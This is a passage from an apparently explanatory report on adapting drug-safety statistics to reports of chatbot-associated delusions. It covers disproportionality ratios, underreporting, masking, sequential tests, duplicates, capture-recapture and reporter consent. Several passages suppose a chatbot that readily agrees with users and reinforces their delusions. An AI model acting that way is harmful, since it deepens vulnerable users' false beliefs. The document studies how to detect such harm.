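Ratios based on a few reports are unreliable. Suppose a new chatbot has only 20 reports, one of them about a delusion, in a database where 0.5% of all reports concern delusions. The expected count is 0.1, so the chatbot has ten times as many delusion reports as expected because of a single report. Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts reduces the ratio to 1.5 ÷ 0.6, or 2.5. The same adjustment would barely change the ratio for a chatbot with 100 delusion reports where 10 were expected, because 100.5 ÷ 10.5 is still 9.6. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. It pulls the ratio towards 1, meaning no difference, and has less effect as reports accumulate.

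Analysts also use a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance. The formula for the ROR, as given in *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, begins with a standard error:

SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) = √(1/30 + 1/970 + 1/40 + 1/7,960) = 0.244

The 95% interval is exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × SE), which is 3.8 to 9.9 for X. The smallest cell contributes most to the standard error, so another thousand complaints about billing would not make the estimate much more precise.

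Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the usual thresholds:

| Measure | Usual threshold | Chatbot X |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with at least three reports and a chi-square of at least 4 | 6, with 30 reports and a chi-square of 69 |
| ROR | 95% interval entirely above 1, with at least three reports (sometimes five) | 3.8 to 9.9, with 30 reports |
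| IC | 95% interval entirely above 0 | About 1.3 at the lower end |

Chi-square measures how far the four counts depart from what chance would usually produce. Some analysts apply the interval rule to the PRR as well. A European Medicines Agency study, for example, required a lower limit above 1 and at least three reports. These cut-offs are conventions. A stricter one produces fewer false alarms but misses more real problems.

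Chatbot X passes every test, but Cutroneo and colleagues would call the result a "signal of disproportionate reporting" and not yet a safety signal, because nobody has read the reports. Nor does a PRR of 6 show that X's users are six times as likely to become deluded. If X had 10 million users and the other chatbots had 20 million between them, there would be 3 reports per million users for X and 2 per million for the others, a ratio of 1.5. If X had only 1 million users, the ratio would be 15. The PRR would be 6 in both cases. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that over 66% of published analyses over-interpreted their results, for instance by claiming causation or calculating risks from reports alone.

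### What silence does to the ratio

All of this assumes that the reports arrive. The next table shows the same example if 80% of the delusion reports are never sent.

| | X: delusions / all reports | Others: delusions / all reports | PRR | ROR (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every report arrives | 30 / 1,000 | 40 / 8,000 | 6.0 | 6.2 (3.8 to 9.9) |
| 80% of delusion reports missing for every chatbot | 6 / 976 | 8 / 7,968 | 6.1 | 6.2 (2.1 to 17.8) |
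| 80% missing for X only | 6 / 976 | 40 / 8,000 | 1.2 | 1.2 (0.5 to 2.9) |

If deluded users of every chatbot are equally unlikely to report, the ratio barely changes and X still stands out. But if the underreporting is concentrated among X's users, the signal disappears, and an analyst who sees six reports where about five were expected would not investigate further. Underreporting can also inflate the signal. If 80% of the delusion reports were missing for every chatbot except X, its PRR would rise to about 30.

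van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, proved the general rule. Their result can be written in terms of *r*, the share of events in each cell that somebody reports:

observed ROR = true ROR × [r(a) × r(d)] ÷ [r(b) × r(c)]

If people report only a fifth of delusions, whichever chatbot they use, then r(a) and r(c) are both 0.2 and cancel out. If X's users report everything half as often as other people do, the reduction affects r(a) and r(b) equally and also cancels out. Underreporting distorts the ratio only when it is specific to a particular harm from a particular product. In the last row of the table, r(a) is 0.2 and the other three are 1, so the observed ratio is a fifth of the true one. Even the "true" ratio describes only people who suffered some kind of harm, not users in general.

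A drug's side effect can be common and still rarely be reported. van der Heijden and colleagues give the example of hair loss during chemotherapy, which doctors and patients rarely report because they accept it as part of treating cancer. Hair loss is much rarer with terbinafine, a drug for fungal nail infections, but patients report it relatively often. Similarly, the chatbot that agrees most readily with its users could receive relatively few reports if it also leaves them least able to doubt their delusions.

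Missing reports make a signal harder to detect even when they are missing at the same rate for every system. In the second row the interval is much wider, and if 95% of delusion reports were missing, X would have only one or two, below the minimum of three. The ratio would still be right on average, but the analyst might have to wait years for enough reports to detect the signal.

Some comparisons remain valid even when under-reporting is specific to one product. In Dutch reports on patients over 50, van der Heijden and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.29 between diuretics and signs of heart failure among patients not taking anti-inflammatory painkillers, and 3.04 among those who were. Under-reporting of heart failure on diuretics could distort both figures. But if it distorted them equally, the association was 3.04 ÷ 1.29, or about 2.4 times, as strong in patients on painkillers. An analyst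 could similarly compare X's odds ratios among users with its memory feature on and users with it off. This would show whether memory makes matters worse, provided that deluded users in both groups are equally likely to report. But a chatbot that remembers a delusion might make it more convincing, and the user therefore less likely to report it.

### What counts as the product?

Drug analysts usually know what counts as the product, but someone studying chatbots has to choose between the company, the app, the underlying model, the exact version and the user's settings. This choice can determine whether a signal appears. Suppose that 100 of X's reports concern a version that was live for five days, and that four of these describe delusions, as do five of the 900 reports on its other versions. Across all versions, 0.9% of X's reports describe delusions, and its PRR against the other chatbots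 is 1.8, just under the usual threshold. The five-day version alone has a share of 4% and a PRR of 8.

Each time the reports are split further, there are more tests to run and fewer reports in each. An analyst who checked 40 versions against 25 kinds of harm would run 1,000 tests. If none of the versions caused any harm, about 25 of the tests would still have a 95% interval entirely above 1 by chance, though the three-report minimum would remove some of them. It would be sensible to record the finest detail available, choose the main groupings in advance and treat anything found by further splitting as a lead to check.

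Drug databases offer a partial precedent, because they can record both a brand name and an active substance. Several companies may build apps on one language model, much as several manufacturers sell the same drug, so a report should name the app and the model separately. It should also include any instructions or companion character that the app's maker has added.

Most reporters will not know these details, and a user may not notice when the company changes them. Martin's sister could say which app he used and roughly when his sleep changed, and the provider could look up which version his account had on those dates. Without the provider's help, an outside analyst would need a public history of every release. Even that would not show which version he had during a staged release, when two people can open the same app on the same day and get different models.

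### What to compare it with

If every chatbot caused delusions equally often, and people complained about each in the same way, every chatbot's PRR for delusions would be close to 1. Comparing chatbots only with one another can therefore show that one is unusual, but not that they all share a harm. Detecting a shared harm would also require reports on other products that people use alone for hours, such as social media or video games. Those products attract different users and different complaints, so any difference between them and chatbots would be harder to interpret.

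Reports about one product can also hide another product's signal, a problem known as masking. Suppose a very popular chatbot accounts for 6,000 of the 8,000 reports in the comparison group, and 210 of those 6,000 describe delusions, as do ten of the other 2,000. The comparison share is then 2.75%, close to X's 3%, so X's PRR is 1.1. If the analyst leaves out the popular chatbot, the comparison share falls to 0.5% and X's PRR is 6 again. Masking is a serious possibility for chatbots because ChatGPT has so many of the users. When analysts suspect it, Cutroneo and colleagues advise repeating the calculation without the reports on the dominant product.

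Unrelated complaints can have the same effect. If a billing error brought X 4,000 extra reports in one month, the share of its reports that described delusions would drop from 30 in 1,000 to 30 in 5,000, and its PRR for delusions would drop from 6 to 1.2, although just as many people had become deluded. An analyst could reduce this problem by comparing only reports of harm to health, as long as they applied the same rule to every chatbot.

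People also use products for reasons connected with the harm. Across all the Dutch patients over 50, reports that mentioned diuretics were more likely to mention signs of heart failure (odds ratio 1.58), but doctors prescribe diuretics for heart failure. Likewise, a companion chatbot may attract people who are isolated or already unwell. Comparing it only with other companion chatbots would make the users more alike, but could also hide a danger common to all of them. Cutroneo and colleagues note that a cancer drug that damages the heart may look unremarkable beside other cancer drugs, because many of them damage it too. They recommend starting with the whole database and adding narrower comparisons when there is a reason to expect a particular bias.

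An analyst who tries several comparison groups and publishes only the most striking result can produce a signal from almost any database. Fusaroli and colleagues report that over 75% of published drug analyses left out essential details such as the comparison group or the threshold. An international panel has since agreed on READUS-PV, a checklist of 14 items that such papers should include. Reports on chatbots attract far more press attention than most drug reports, so analysts who study them have even more reason to state their comparison group and threshold.

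### Naming the event

The analyst also needs coders to use terms consistently. If five families describe much the same thing and coders file two reports under "delusion", two under "mania" and one under "spiritual crisis", no term reaches the minimum of three reports. Grouping related terms solves this, but a group that is too broad includes different kinds of cases. "Unhealthy attachment to a chatbot" might include Martin and thousands of people who simply enjoy the conversation.

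MedDRA, the vocabulary that drug regulators use, already has terms for delusions and mania. It was not designed to capture details such as whether the user believes the chatbot is conscious or trusts it more than friends, so a chatbot database would need extra fields for these. Coders might apply a term such as "AI psychosis" more readily when a report names a chatbot they have read about. They could avoid this by coding each report with the product's name hidden, as the experts at Columbia did when they reclassified events in the antidepressant trials.

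### When the product changes overnight

When a chatbot is updated, analysts can compare reports about it from before and after the change. Most of the users are the same people, so this comparison avoids many of the differences between one chatbot's customers and another's. But reports have to be sorted by when the trouble began, and those about recent harm are still arriving, so the newest version will tend to look safer than it is.

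Public health agencies correct for reporting delays with nowcasting, which means using past delays to estimate how many reports are still to come. Abraham and colleagues apply this method to AI incidents. If 40% of families usually report within a month, 20 reports about last month's episodes suggest an eventual total of about 50. The estimate would be too high if publicity made families report sooner than before, because some of the reports the analyst expected later would already have arrived.

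Changes in use may appear sooner than reports of harm. Dai and colleagues mention an analysis of Reddit's ChatGPT forum in which posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support seemed to increase substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. An analyst watching the forum could have seen this almost as it happened. The increase would not have been evidence of harm, but it might have helped the analyst decide where to look for harm.

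### Testing reports as they arrive

An analyst who runs these calculations once a year may find a fault long after the company has replaced the version. Running them every week makes false alarms more likely. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the analyst repeats it on fresh data each week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Repeating the test on the same growing database raises the chance less, but it still ends up well above 5%.

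*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes sequential tests, which allow repeated checking, to find groups of people who suffer more harm than others from a single system. Each test compares a group's share of the reports, μ, with its known share of the system's users, μ₀. The null hypothesis, which the test may reject, is that μ is no greater than β × μ₀, where β is a multiple the analyst chooses. For example, if men under 30 make up 10% of a chatbot's users and β is 2, the null hypothesis is that they account for no more than 20% of the delusion reports.

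One of their tests works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of £1 and bets on whether each new report will concern a man under 30. With a moderate bet, the stake is multiplied by 1.4 if it does and by 0.9 if it doesn't. If such men account for 20% of reports, the stake will not grow on average, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, and the probability that it ever reaches £10 is at most one in ten, however often the analyst looks. A large win is therefore evidence that the men's share is higher than 20%. If it is 40%, the stake will usually pass £10 after about 30 reports.

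An analyst who watches many groups at once needs a higher threshold. For 29 groups, raising an alarm only when a stake reaches £290 keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 10%. Because winnings multiply, this raises the number of reports needed only from about 30 to about 80. The published test also adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in.

To infer harm from reports, the analyst must make an assumption about who reports. Dai and colleagues define a group's report-to-incidence ratio as the number of reports it sends divided by the number of harms it suffers. If this ratio is at most *b* times the population average, a group that the test flags for sending more than β times its share of reports must have a relative risk of at least β ÷ *b*. Suppose that no group over-reports by more than 25%. If a group sends more than 1.75 times its share of reports, its members suffer harm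 at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average user.

This assumption limits only over-reporting, so it guards against falsely flagging a group or product but not against missing harms that go unreported. If a group has four times the average risk but its members report each harm a quarter as often as average, its share of the reports will equal its share of the users (4 × ¼ = 1), and the sequential test will not flag it. An analyst therefore can't conclude that a group is safe just because the test didn't flag it.

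Dai and colleagues tried their tests on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They processed the reports in the order they arrived and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β set at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected. However, the researchers already knew which of the many possible side effects to test. An analyst in early 2021 would have needed the first published case reports to know to test for myocarditis.

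Their loan experiment is closer to the problem of insight. It used records of about 183,000 applicants whom three large American lenders had turned down for mortgages in 2019. The harm was being refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had filed reports, so the team simulated them in three ways. In the first, 90% of the refused applicants with healthy finances complained, but only 10% of those in the worst financial position did. In the second, everyone complained. The third reversed the first, so the people with the strongest grievance were the least likely to complain.

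With β at 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 638, 519 and 403 reports respectively. The groups it flagged had actually experienced such refusals at 1.65 to 1.70 times the average rate, even when most of the wronged applicants did not report them. A faster but less rigorous test did worse. In one run with the reversed pattern and β at 1.6, the groups it flagged had on average only 1.05 times the usual rate.

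The betting test probably still worked because the underreporting was spread across all the groups. Whether a simulated applicant complained depended on their finances, not directly on their race, sex or age. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if wronged members of one group complained much less often than those of another, which is the pattern that hid Chatbot X. Raising β also made the test far slower. At β = 1.8, it needed an average of 4,629 to 16,425 reports, which a database of chatbot delusions might take years to collect.

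A provider could adapt the method to a staged release by treating the people who have the new version as a group. If they made up 10% of users but 30% of those named in delusion reports, the provider could stop the release before everyone else received it. An outsider would need to know what share of users had the new version to run this test.

### After a signal

When a ratio exceeds the threshold, analysts reread the reports. They merge duplicates, check versions and dates, and consider whether an earlier illness, drugs or lost sleep could explain each case. Suppose they remove ten of X's 30 delusion reports as duplicates or jokes. X's PRR falls from 6 to about 4. But they must also check the other chatbots' 40 reports just as strictly. If they remove a third of those too, the ratio returns to about 6.

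Reviewers need the full accounts for this. Cutroneo and colleagues note that the FDA publishes the coded fields of its reports but withholds the narratives to protect patients' privacy, so outside researchers may have to request them. The problem would be worse for a chatbot database, since the most informative narrative is often the conversation itself.

Regulators often change a drug's label in response to a signal, but the change does not prove that later research confirmed the harm. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed 603 potential signals that the FDA reported from its database between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, and 322 of those (78%) had led to action, nearly always a label change. Among resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, researchers found relevant published studies for 57, and these studies supported the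 FDA's action in only 17 cases. Some of the other signals may have been real, because the FDA also sees evidence that it does not publish.

Repeating the analysis in another database is an easy next step. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, an editorial from October 2026, recommends this for drugs because a disproportionality estimate reflects the reporting process as much as the drug. A signal that appeared in both British and Japanese reports would be harder to attribute to newspaper coverage in one country.

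To estimate risk, researchers need data that don't depend on people's decisions to report. A cohort study, like the one sketched earlier for clinic patients, records chatbot use first and then counts who becomes ill. A case-control study starts with people who are already ill and compares their past chatbot use with that of similar people who are not, which suits rare outcomes. Suppose researchers recruited 200 people with a first episode of psychosis and 800 similar people without one, and found that 60 of the first group and 120 of the second had used a chatbot heavily in a chosen period before the symptoms began. The odds ratio would be (60 ÷ 140) ÷ (120 ÷ 680), or 2.4. Because psychosis is rare, that would be close to the relative risk if the controls were well chosen. The result would not depend on whether anyone had suspected the chatbot, but researchers would have to date the first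 symptoms correctly, because heavy use could itself be an early symptom.

Researchers can also compare people with themselves, using a self-controlled study to check whether someone's episodes tended to begin in weeks of heavy chatbot use rather than in other weeks. This removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as Martin having an uncle with bipolar disorder, but not of lost sleep, which may come and go with chatbot use. Coste (2022), in *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, reviewed ways of finding signals in routine health data and found no method that was best in every study, though limited evidence favoured self-controlled designs.

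The most informative study would link conversation logs to health records, if users agreed and the law allowed it. The logs would show how long people used the system, and which version, before their first symptom. The health records would show who became ill after they stopped using it. If a provider released an update to randomly chosen users first, researchers could compare them with everyone else and largely rule out that sicker people had sought out the new version.

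Such a study would have to be very large. Suppose 30 in every 100,000 users develop psychosis for the first time each year. A million users would then include about 12 new cases in two weeks. If the update doubled the rate, a million users who received it would include about 23, and a difference of that size could still be due to chance. Researchers would need more users, a longer comparison or a more common outcome, such as several nights in a row without sleep.

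## Who goes unreported, and who is reported too often?

Martin's sister notices when he cancels dinner, but a man with the same delusion who lives alone and has stopped answering his phone may go through the same six weeks without anyone reporting it. A case that a newspaper covers and a lawyer then takes up may enter a database several times. More reports will not fix either problem if they come from the same kinds of people.

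### People with nobody close by

The best evidence on isolation comes from psychosis services. *Ethnic variations in duration of untreated psychosis* (Oduola, Craig and Morgan, 2020) used the records of 558 patients with first-episode psychosis in two south London boroughs to measure the time from first psychotic symptoms to first contact with adult mental health services.

| Patient's circumstances | Patients | Median delay |
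|---|---:|---:|
| Lived alone | 161 | 116 days |
| Lived with family | 325 | 90 days |
| Reported to be socially isolated | 248 | 132 days |
| Not reported to be isolated | 223 | 61 days |

The delay was also shorter when relatives helped to seek care. Living alone made less difference than isolation did, which is plausible, since a person can live alone and phone a sister every day, or live with parents and hardly speak to them. Delays also varied widely within each group, ranging from 30 to 531 days for the middle half of those who lived alone.

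Isolation may not have caused the whole difference. *Associations between rural/urban status, duration of untreated psychosis and mode of onset*, a study from the East of England, found a median delay of 619.5 days when psychosis had developed slowly and 17 days when it had begun suddenly. Someone who becomes ill over two years may lose friends in that time, so a slow onset could explain both the isolation and the delay. Both studies also leave out everyone who never reached a service.

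Isolation makes chatbot surveillance especially hard because it may be both a reason for heavy use and a result of it. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot for company, and someone who spends six hours a day with one has less time for friends. Research by OpenAI and MIT linked isolation and heavy use without showing which came first. Either way, the heaviest users may have few people around them to notice harm.

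Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 isolated users and 100,000 who see family or friends often. It harms 200 of the isolated users and 100 of the others. If somebody reports 1% of the harms to isolated users and 10% of the rest, the database will receive two reports about isolated users and ten about the others. The isolated users' risk is twice as high, but it will look a fifth as high. A companion app that attracts lonely people could look safer than an office assistant for the same reason.

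Clinicians could report for some users who have no relative to do so, but not everyone can reach a clinician. The *Systematic review of pathways to care in the U.S. for Black individuals* describes a group of 42 Black patients in hospital with a first episode of psychosis. Those who had no health insurance, had money problems or faced at least four other barriers, such as transport or working hours, had gone untreated for longer. The group was small, and all of the patients eventually reached a hospital.

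In south London, the median delay was 36.5 days for patients who came through an emergency department and 188 days for those whose GP referred them. Oduola and colleagues suggest that alarmed relatives or the police take people with sudden or disruptive illness to emergency departments. Clinicians may therefore see these patients long before they see a man who lives quietly at home and pays his bills but believes that a chatbot has chosen him.

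### After the news coverage

Publicity can multiply reports within weeks. In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted reports to the national monitoring centre before and after journalists covered patients' complaints. Reports averaged six a month before the coverage, 25.5 after newspaper and online stories, and 79.25 during four months of television coverage. The average was six again over the four other months for which the paper gives a total, one before the television coverage and three after it.

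Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television bulletins had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. Reports of dizziness, which they had not, rose from 0.2 to 7. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect become more likely to experience it or to blame the medicine for an ordinary symptom. This is probably part of the explanation, but monthly counts can't separate it from the simpler possibility that some patients had felt ill since the switch and learned from the news that they could report it.

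The same uncertainty would follow a documentary about chatbots and delusions. The broadcast could reduce under-reporting and add false cases at the same time, because some viewers would recognise a real case they had put down to stress, and others would blame a chatbot for an illness it had nothing to do with.

Official warnings do not always have this effect. In *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020) examined 11 substances that European regulators had added to their list for additional monitoring. None showed an immediate jump in reports, and the only significant increase was gradual. The leaflet symbol that marks these drugs probably reaches fewer people than television news does.

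### Illness that would have begun anyway

Coincidence and publicity can produce a large signal, as reports linking paracetamol in pregnancy to autism show. *A Noisy Signal?* (Tezel Yalçın, Yalçın and colleagues, 2026) found 1,776 such reports in FAERS that named no other drug. FAERS received fewer than 30 a year before 2022, but 562 in 2023, 109 in 2024 and 1,051 in 2025. Consumers sent 98.6% of the 1,776. The reporting odds ratio was 69.8, far above the usual threshold for a signal. By contrast, a meta-analysis cited in the paper, which used diagnoses confirmed by doctors, found an odds ratio of 1.10, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.24 that includes 1, the value for no effect.

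Paracetamol is the most commonly used painkiller in pregnancy, so many mothers of autistic children will have taken it even if it has no effect on autism. A mother who hears that the two are linked can truthfully report both. Tezel Yalçın and colleagues think media attention, lawsuits and political statements explain the surge. The US government announced a possible link on 22 September 2025, according to the review *Paracetamol in pregnancy*. The announcement came too late to explain the 562 reports in 2023, and only weeks before the researchers' data ended. The yearly totals do not show how many of the 2025 reports came before the announcement.

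Chatbots have so many users that even a harmless one could attract reports of psychosis, and publicity could multiply them. Suppose such a chatbot has 100 million users, and 30 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year. About 30,000 of its users would then develop psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. If one family in a thousand blamed the chatbot and reported it, there would be 30 reports. If a documentary persuaded one in a hundred to do so, there would be 300, even though no more people had become ill. Many of those reports would describe real psychosis and heavy use, and some would include alarming messages that users wrote while becoming psychotic.

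### Reports from law firms

Lawsuits can distort a database more than news stories do, because law firms look for people who used a product and suffered a particular harm. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied FAERS reports of osteonecrosis (death of bone tissue) outside the jaw. They found 7,027 such cases for tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug that was the subject of a mass lawsuit over bone and kidney injuries. Lawyers had filed 84.5% of them, and health professionals had filed only 148, or about 2%.

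| Reports on tenofovir and osteonecrosis | Reporting odds ratio |
|---|---:|
| All American reports | 157.9 |
| American health professionals only | 6.33 |
| Canada, all reports (three cases) | 6.24 |
| Japan, all reports (18 cases) | 10.5 |

The lawyers' clients may well have had osteonecrosis, but nobody was searching as hard for it in people who took other drugs, so the comparison became meaningless. The smaller ratios don't prove that tenofovir damages bone either, because HIV patients have other reasons to develop osteonecrosis. Among Japanese reports on HIV patients alone, the ratio was 2.75.

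Removing the lawyers' reports is not enough to correct for this. Qi and colleagues began with 47 drugs that showed a signal for osteonecrosis. When they removed the reports coded as coming from lawyers, 46 drugs still showed the signal, and when they kept only health professionals' reports, 35 did. They explain that a law firm's client may report as a consumer, or through a manufacturer that leaves the reporter's occupation blank, so counting the reports coded as lawyers' gives only a minimum estimate of litigation's influence.

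However, keeping only professionals' reports can miss real harm. *Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia* describes a similar pattern for docetaxel, a cancer drug involved in lawsuits over permanent hair loss. The drug's signal for hair loss was much weaker in professionals' reports than in the full set. Litigation had probably inflated the signal in the full set, but doctors also rarely report hair loss from chemotherapy, so the signal in their reports may have been too weak. For chatbots, this filter would discard most reports from relatives, who may be the only people to have seen the change.

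Litigation already influences which chatbot cases the public hears about. Chung and colleagues point out that a lawsuit gives journalists named people and documents to report on, and that families are more likely to sue over a death. Of the articles they coded for severity, 19 of the 21 about minors concerned a fatal case, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults under 65. Of all 71 articles, 51 were about a man or boy and eight were about a woman or girl. Because these figures count articles rather than cases, they don't show that boys are at greater risk.

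### One case, several reports

Suppose Martin's sister, his doctor and a lawyer all report his case. The sister writes that he stopped sleeping and believes he can open bank vaults. The doctor reports a first manic episode in a man of 34. The lawyer reports psychiatric injury and financial loss, and gives the date Martin signed the papers. Software that matches reports by event and date would probably count Martin as three people.

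FDA staff found that duplicate reports of the same case often differ in their details. In *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) read 2,297 reports from 12 of the agency's safety reviews and judged 901 of them (39%) to be duplicates. Those 901 reports described only 237 cases, one of which had 21 reports. The coded events matched across all reports in 29% of the duplicate sets, and all seven details the team compared, including age, sex and country, matched in 16%.

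The 39% comes from a convenience sample of reviews in which the share of duplicates ranged from none to 94%, so it is not a rate for the whole database. The scoping review *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* gives a rate of 2.5% for the World Health Organization's database between 2000 and 2010, based on the half of reports with enough detail to check. Most of the duplicates Janiczak and colleagues found came from health professionals, often through foreign regulators or published case reports, rather than from a relative and a doctor describing the same patient.

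Software that compares the written accounts can help find duplicates, but it also merges reports about different people. When Janiczak and colleagues compared reports within a single safety review, a similarity threshold that flagged 92% of duplicate pairs also flagged 30% of non-duplicate pairs. False matches could be more common among chatbot reports. For example, two men in their thirties may both have stopped sleeping in May and announced a mathematical discovery, and both families may have picked up the word "spiral" from the same support group.

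### Estimating what every source missed

Duplicates are also useful because, when two sources collect cases separately, the overlap gives a clue to how many cases both have missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then estimate the total from the share of marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose families report 60 cases of chatbot-associated delusions and clinicians report 40, with 12 cases on both lists. That makes 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different people. Clinicians found 12 of the families' 60 cases, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all cases, their 40 cases are a fifth of the total:

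estimated total = (60 × 40) ÷ 12 = 200

On this estimate, 112 people are on neither list.

Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022) used the same calculation in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* to estimate how many kidney injuries drugs had caused at one French hospital over six months. They found 445 in the hospital's records and 36 in the national reporting database, with 27 in both. The estimated total was (445 × 36) ÷ 27, or about 593 injuries, so the 36 reports covered only 6.1% of them.

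Capture-recapture assumes that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Lists from families and clinicians violate this assumption, because families bring patients to clinicians. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) compare such referrals to setting aside fish from the first net and counting them in the second. The referrals make the overlap between the lists too large, so the estimate of total cases is too small.

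Suppose seven of the 12 shared cases reached a clinician only because a relative took the person there. Clinicians then found 33 cases by themselves, five of which families had also reported. Without the seven referrals, the estimate is (60 × 33) ÷ 5 = 396, almost double the original. One referral more or less would change it considerably, to 340 if there were six and 480 if there were eight.

Other errors push the estimate up. If analysts fail to match four of the 12 shared cases, the overlap falls to eight and the estimate rises to 300. If 20 of the families' 60 cases are illnesses wrongly blamed on a chatbot, and none of those 20 is on the clinicians' list, the correct figure is (40 × 40) ÷ 12, or about 133. So the estimate of 200 could be too high, even though referrals alone would make it too low.

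No adjustment to these lists can reveal people who had no chance of being on either. If another 300, or even 3,000, affected users live alone and never see a clinician, the lists will still contain 60 and 40 cases with 12 in common, and the estimate will still be 200.

*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a study of hospital harm, found 498 adverse events in patients' records, of which only 18 appeared in any reporting system. Professionals had reported ten of these and patients nine, with one reported by both. Capture-recapture using only those reports gives an estimate of (10 × 9) ÷ 1 = 90 events, less than a fifth of the number found in the records. An overlap of one is too small for a reliable estimate, but someone without the records could not have known how far off it was.

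A third list helps researchers examine the links between sources, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of such studies, recommends at least three lists. But Jones and colleagues show that three may not be enough. They used English lists of people with drug problems from treatment services, arrests and probation, which together named 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the lists perfectly, but their estimates of the true number ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Researchers would normally choose the model that gave the highest estimate, which experts considered infeasible. The police and probation services were referring people to treatment, and researchers could not tell from the counts alone which model handled those referrals correctly.

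For chatbots, the natural third list would be users the provider identified from its logs. It could include people with no relatives or doctor, but matching account names to patients would be hard.

### Partial remedies

The easiest improvement is to ask every reporter whether the affected person lives alone and how often they see family or friends. In the south London study, about 30% of patients with known living arrangements lived alone. If only 5% of the people in chatbot reports lived alone, the scheme would probably be missing many who do, although chatbot users may differ from those patients. The answers would show which groups were underreported but would not supply the missing reports.

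A form should also record how the reporter heard about the scheme, whether a lawyer is involved, and whether a relative brought the person to the clinician. Jones and colleagues recommend recording referrals and the date each person entered each source, so that analysts can remove likely referrals before estimating a total.

A chart of monthly report counts alongside the dates of major news stories, lawsuits and warnings would let readers judge whether publicity might explain a surge. The chart should split each count by when the reported episodes began. If a scheme received 100 reports in the month after a documentary, and 80 described episodes that began before it, the documentary could not have caused those 80 episodes, but could only have prompted people to report them or to blame the chatbot. For drugs, such a chart would be fairly easy to produce from AEMS, the FDA platform that Lakhan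 analysed.

Linking records is the best way to remove duplicates. *Adverse Events Following Pandemic A (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Pregnant Women* describes how Taiwan's health authorities did this for miscarriages after the 2009 swine flu vaccine. They matched reports to insurance records using each resident's unique identifier, and allowed the dates to differ by up to a week because people misremember them. Chatbot accounts have no such identifier, and linked medical records would still leave out people who never sought care.

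To estimate how many reports are wrong, investigators could check a random sample. Dai and colleagues' guide to designing reporting systems includes this option. If clinicians examined 100 of 1,000 reports and confirmed a delusional episode during heavy chatbot use in 60, the number of such episodes among the 1,000 would probably be between 500 and 700. This would correct the estimate for mistaken and invented reports, but it could not show whether the chatbot had caused the real episodes, or how many people had gone unreported.

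To reach those people, a provider needs to survey a random sample of users instead of relying on reports. It could invite 20,000 users and ask them every few months about sleep, work, spending and hospital stays. Someone who lacks insight can often answer such questions, and no relative has to report the problem. However, at the invented rate of 30 in 100,000, only six of the 20,000 would develop psychosis for the first time in a year. The provider could invite a larger share of its heaviest users, then give each of their answers less weight so that the results still represented all users.

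Isolated or ill users may also ignore the survey invitation. If 2% of those invited were in serious trouble, and they answered half as often as everyone else, the survey estimate would be about 1%. The provider could at least compare how people who replied and people who did not reply used the chatbot. If those who did not reply used it far more often at four in the morning, the survey probably missed many of the people it was meant to find.

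## May someone report on another person without consent?

In most cases, Martin's sister may report on him without his consent. Her report would describe his sleep, his spending and his state of mind. He would see no reason for it, and he would probably be furious if he learned of it during his six weeks. Doctors and companies face stricter rules, which depend on who receives the report and whether it identifies him.

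### Reports and alerts

A surveillance report adds a case to a database so that analysts can look for a pattern, whereas an alert sends help to a particular person. They are easy to confuse because both start when someone notices that Martin is unwell, but they require different information and different safeguards.

| | Surveillance report | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To learn whether a product harms people | To get help to one person |
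| Identity | A code is enough | A name and a way to reach the person |
| Most useful details | Product, version, dates, symptoms, earlier illness | Present danger, location, who is nearby |
| Threshold | A suspicion | Serious danger, usually soon |
| Main safeguard | Removing identity | Human review before anyone acts |
| Result of a mistake | A wrong entry that analysts can allow for | A frightened person, perhaps with police at the door |

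If 40 of 100 reports are mistaken, an analyst can adjust for them when estimating a total. But if every report also triggered a police visit, nobody could undo the 40 mistaken visits.

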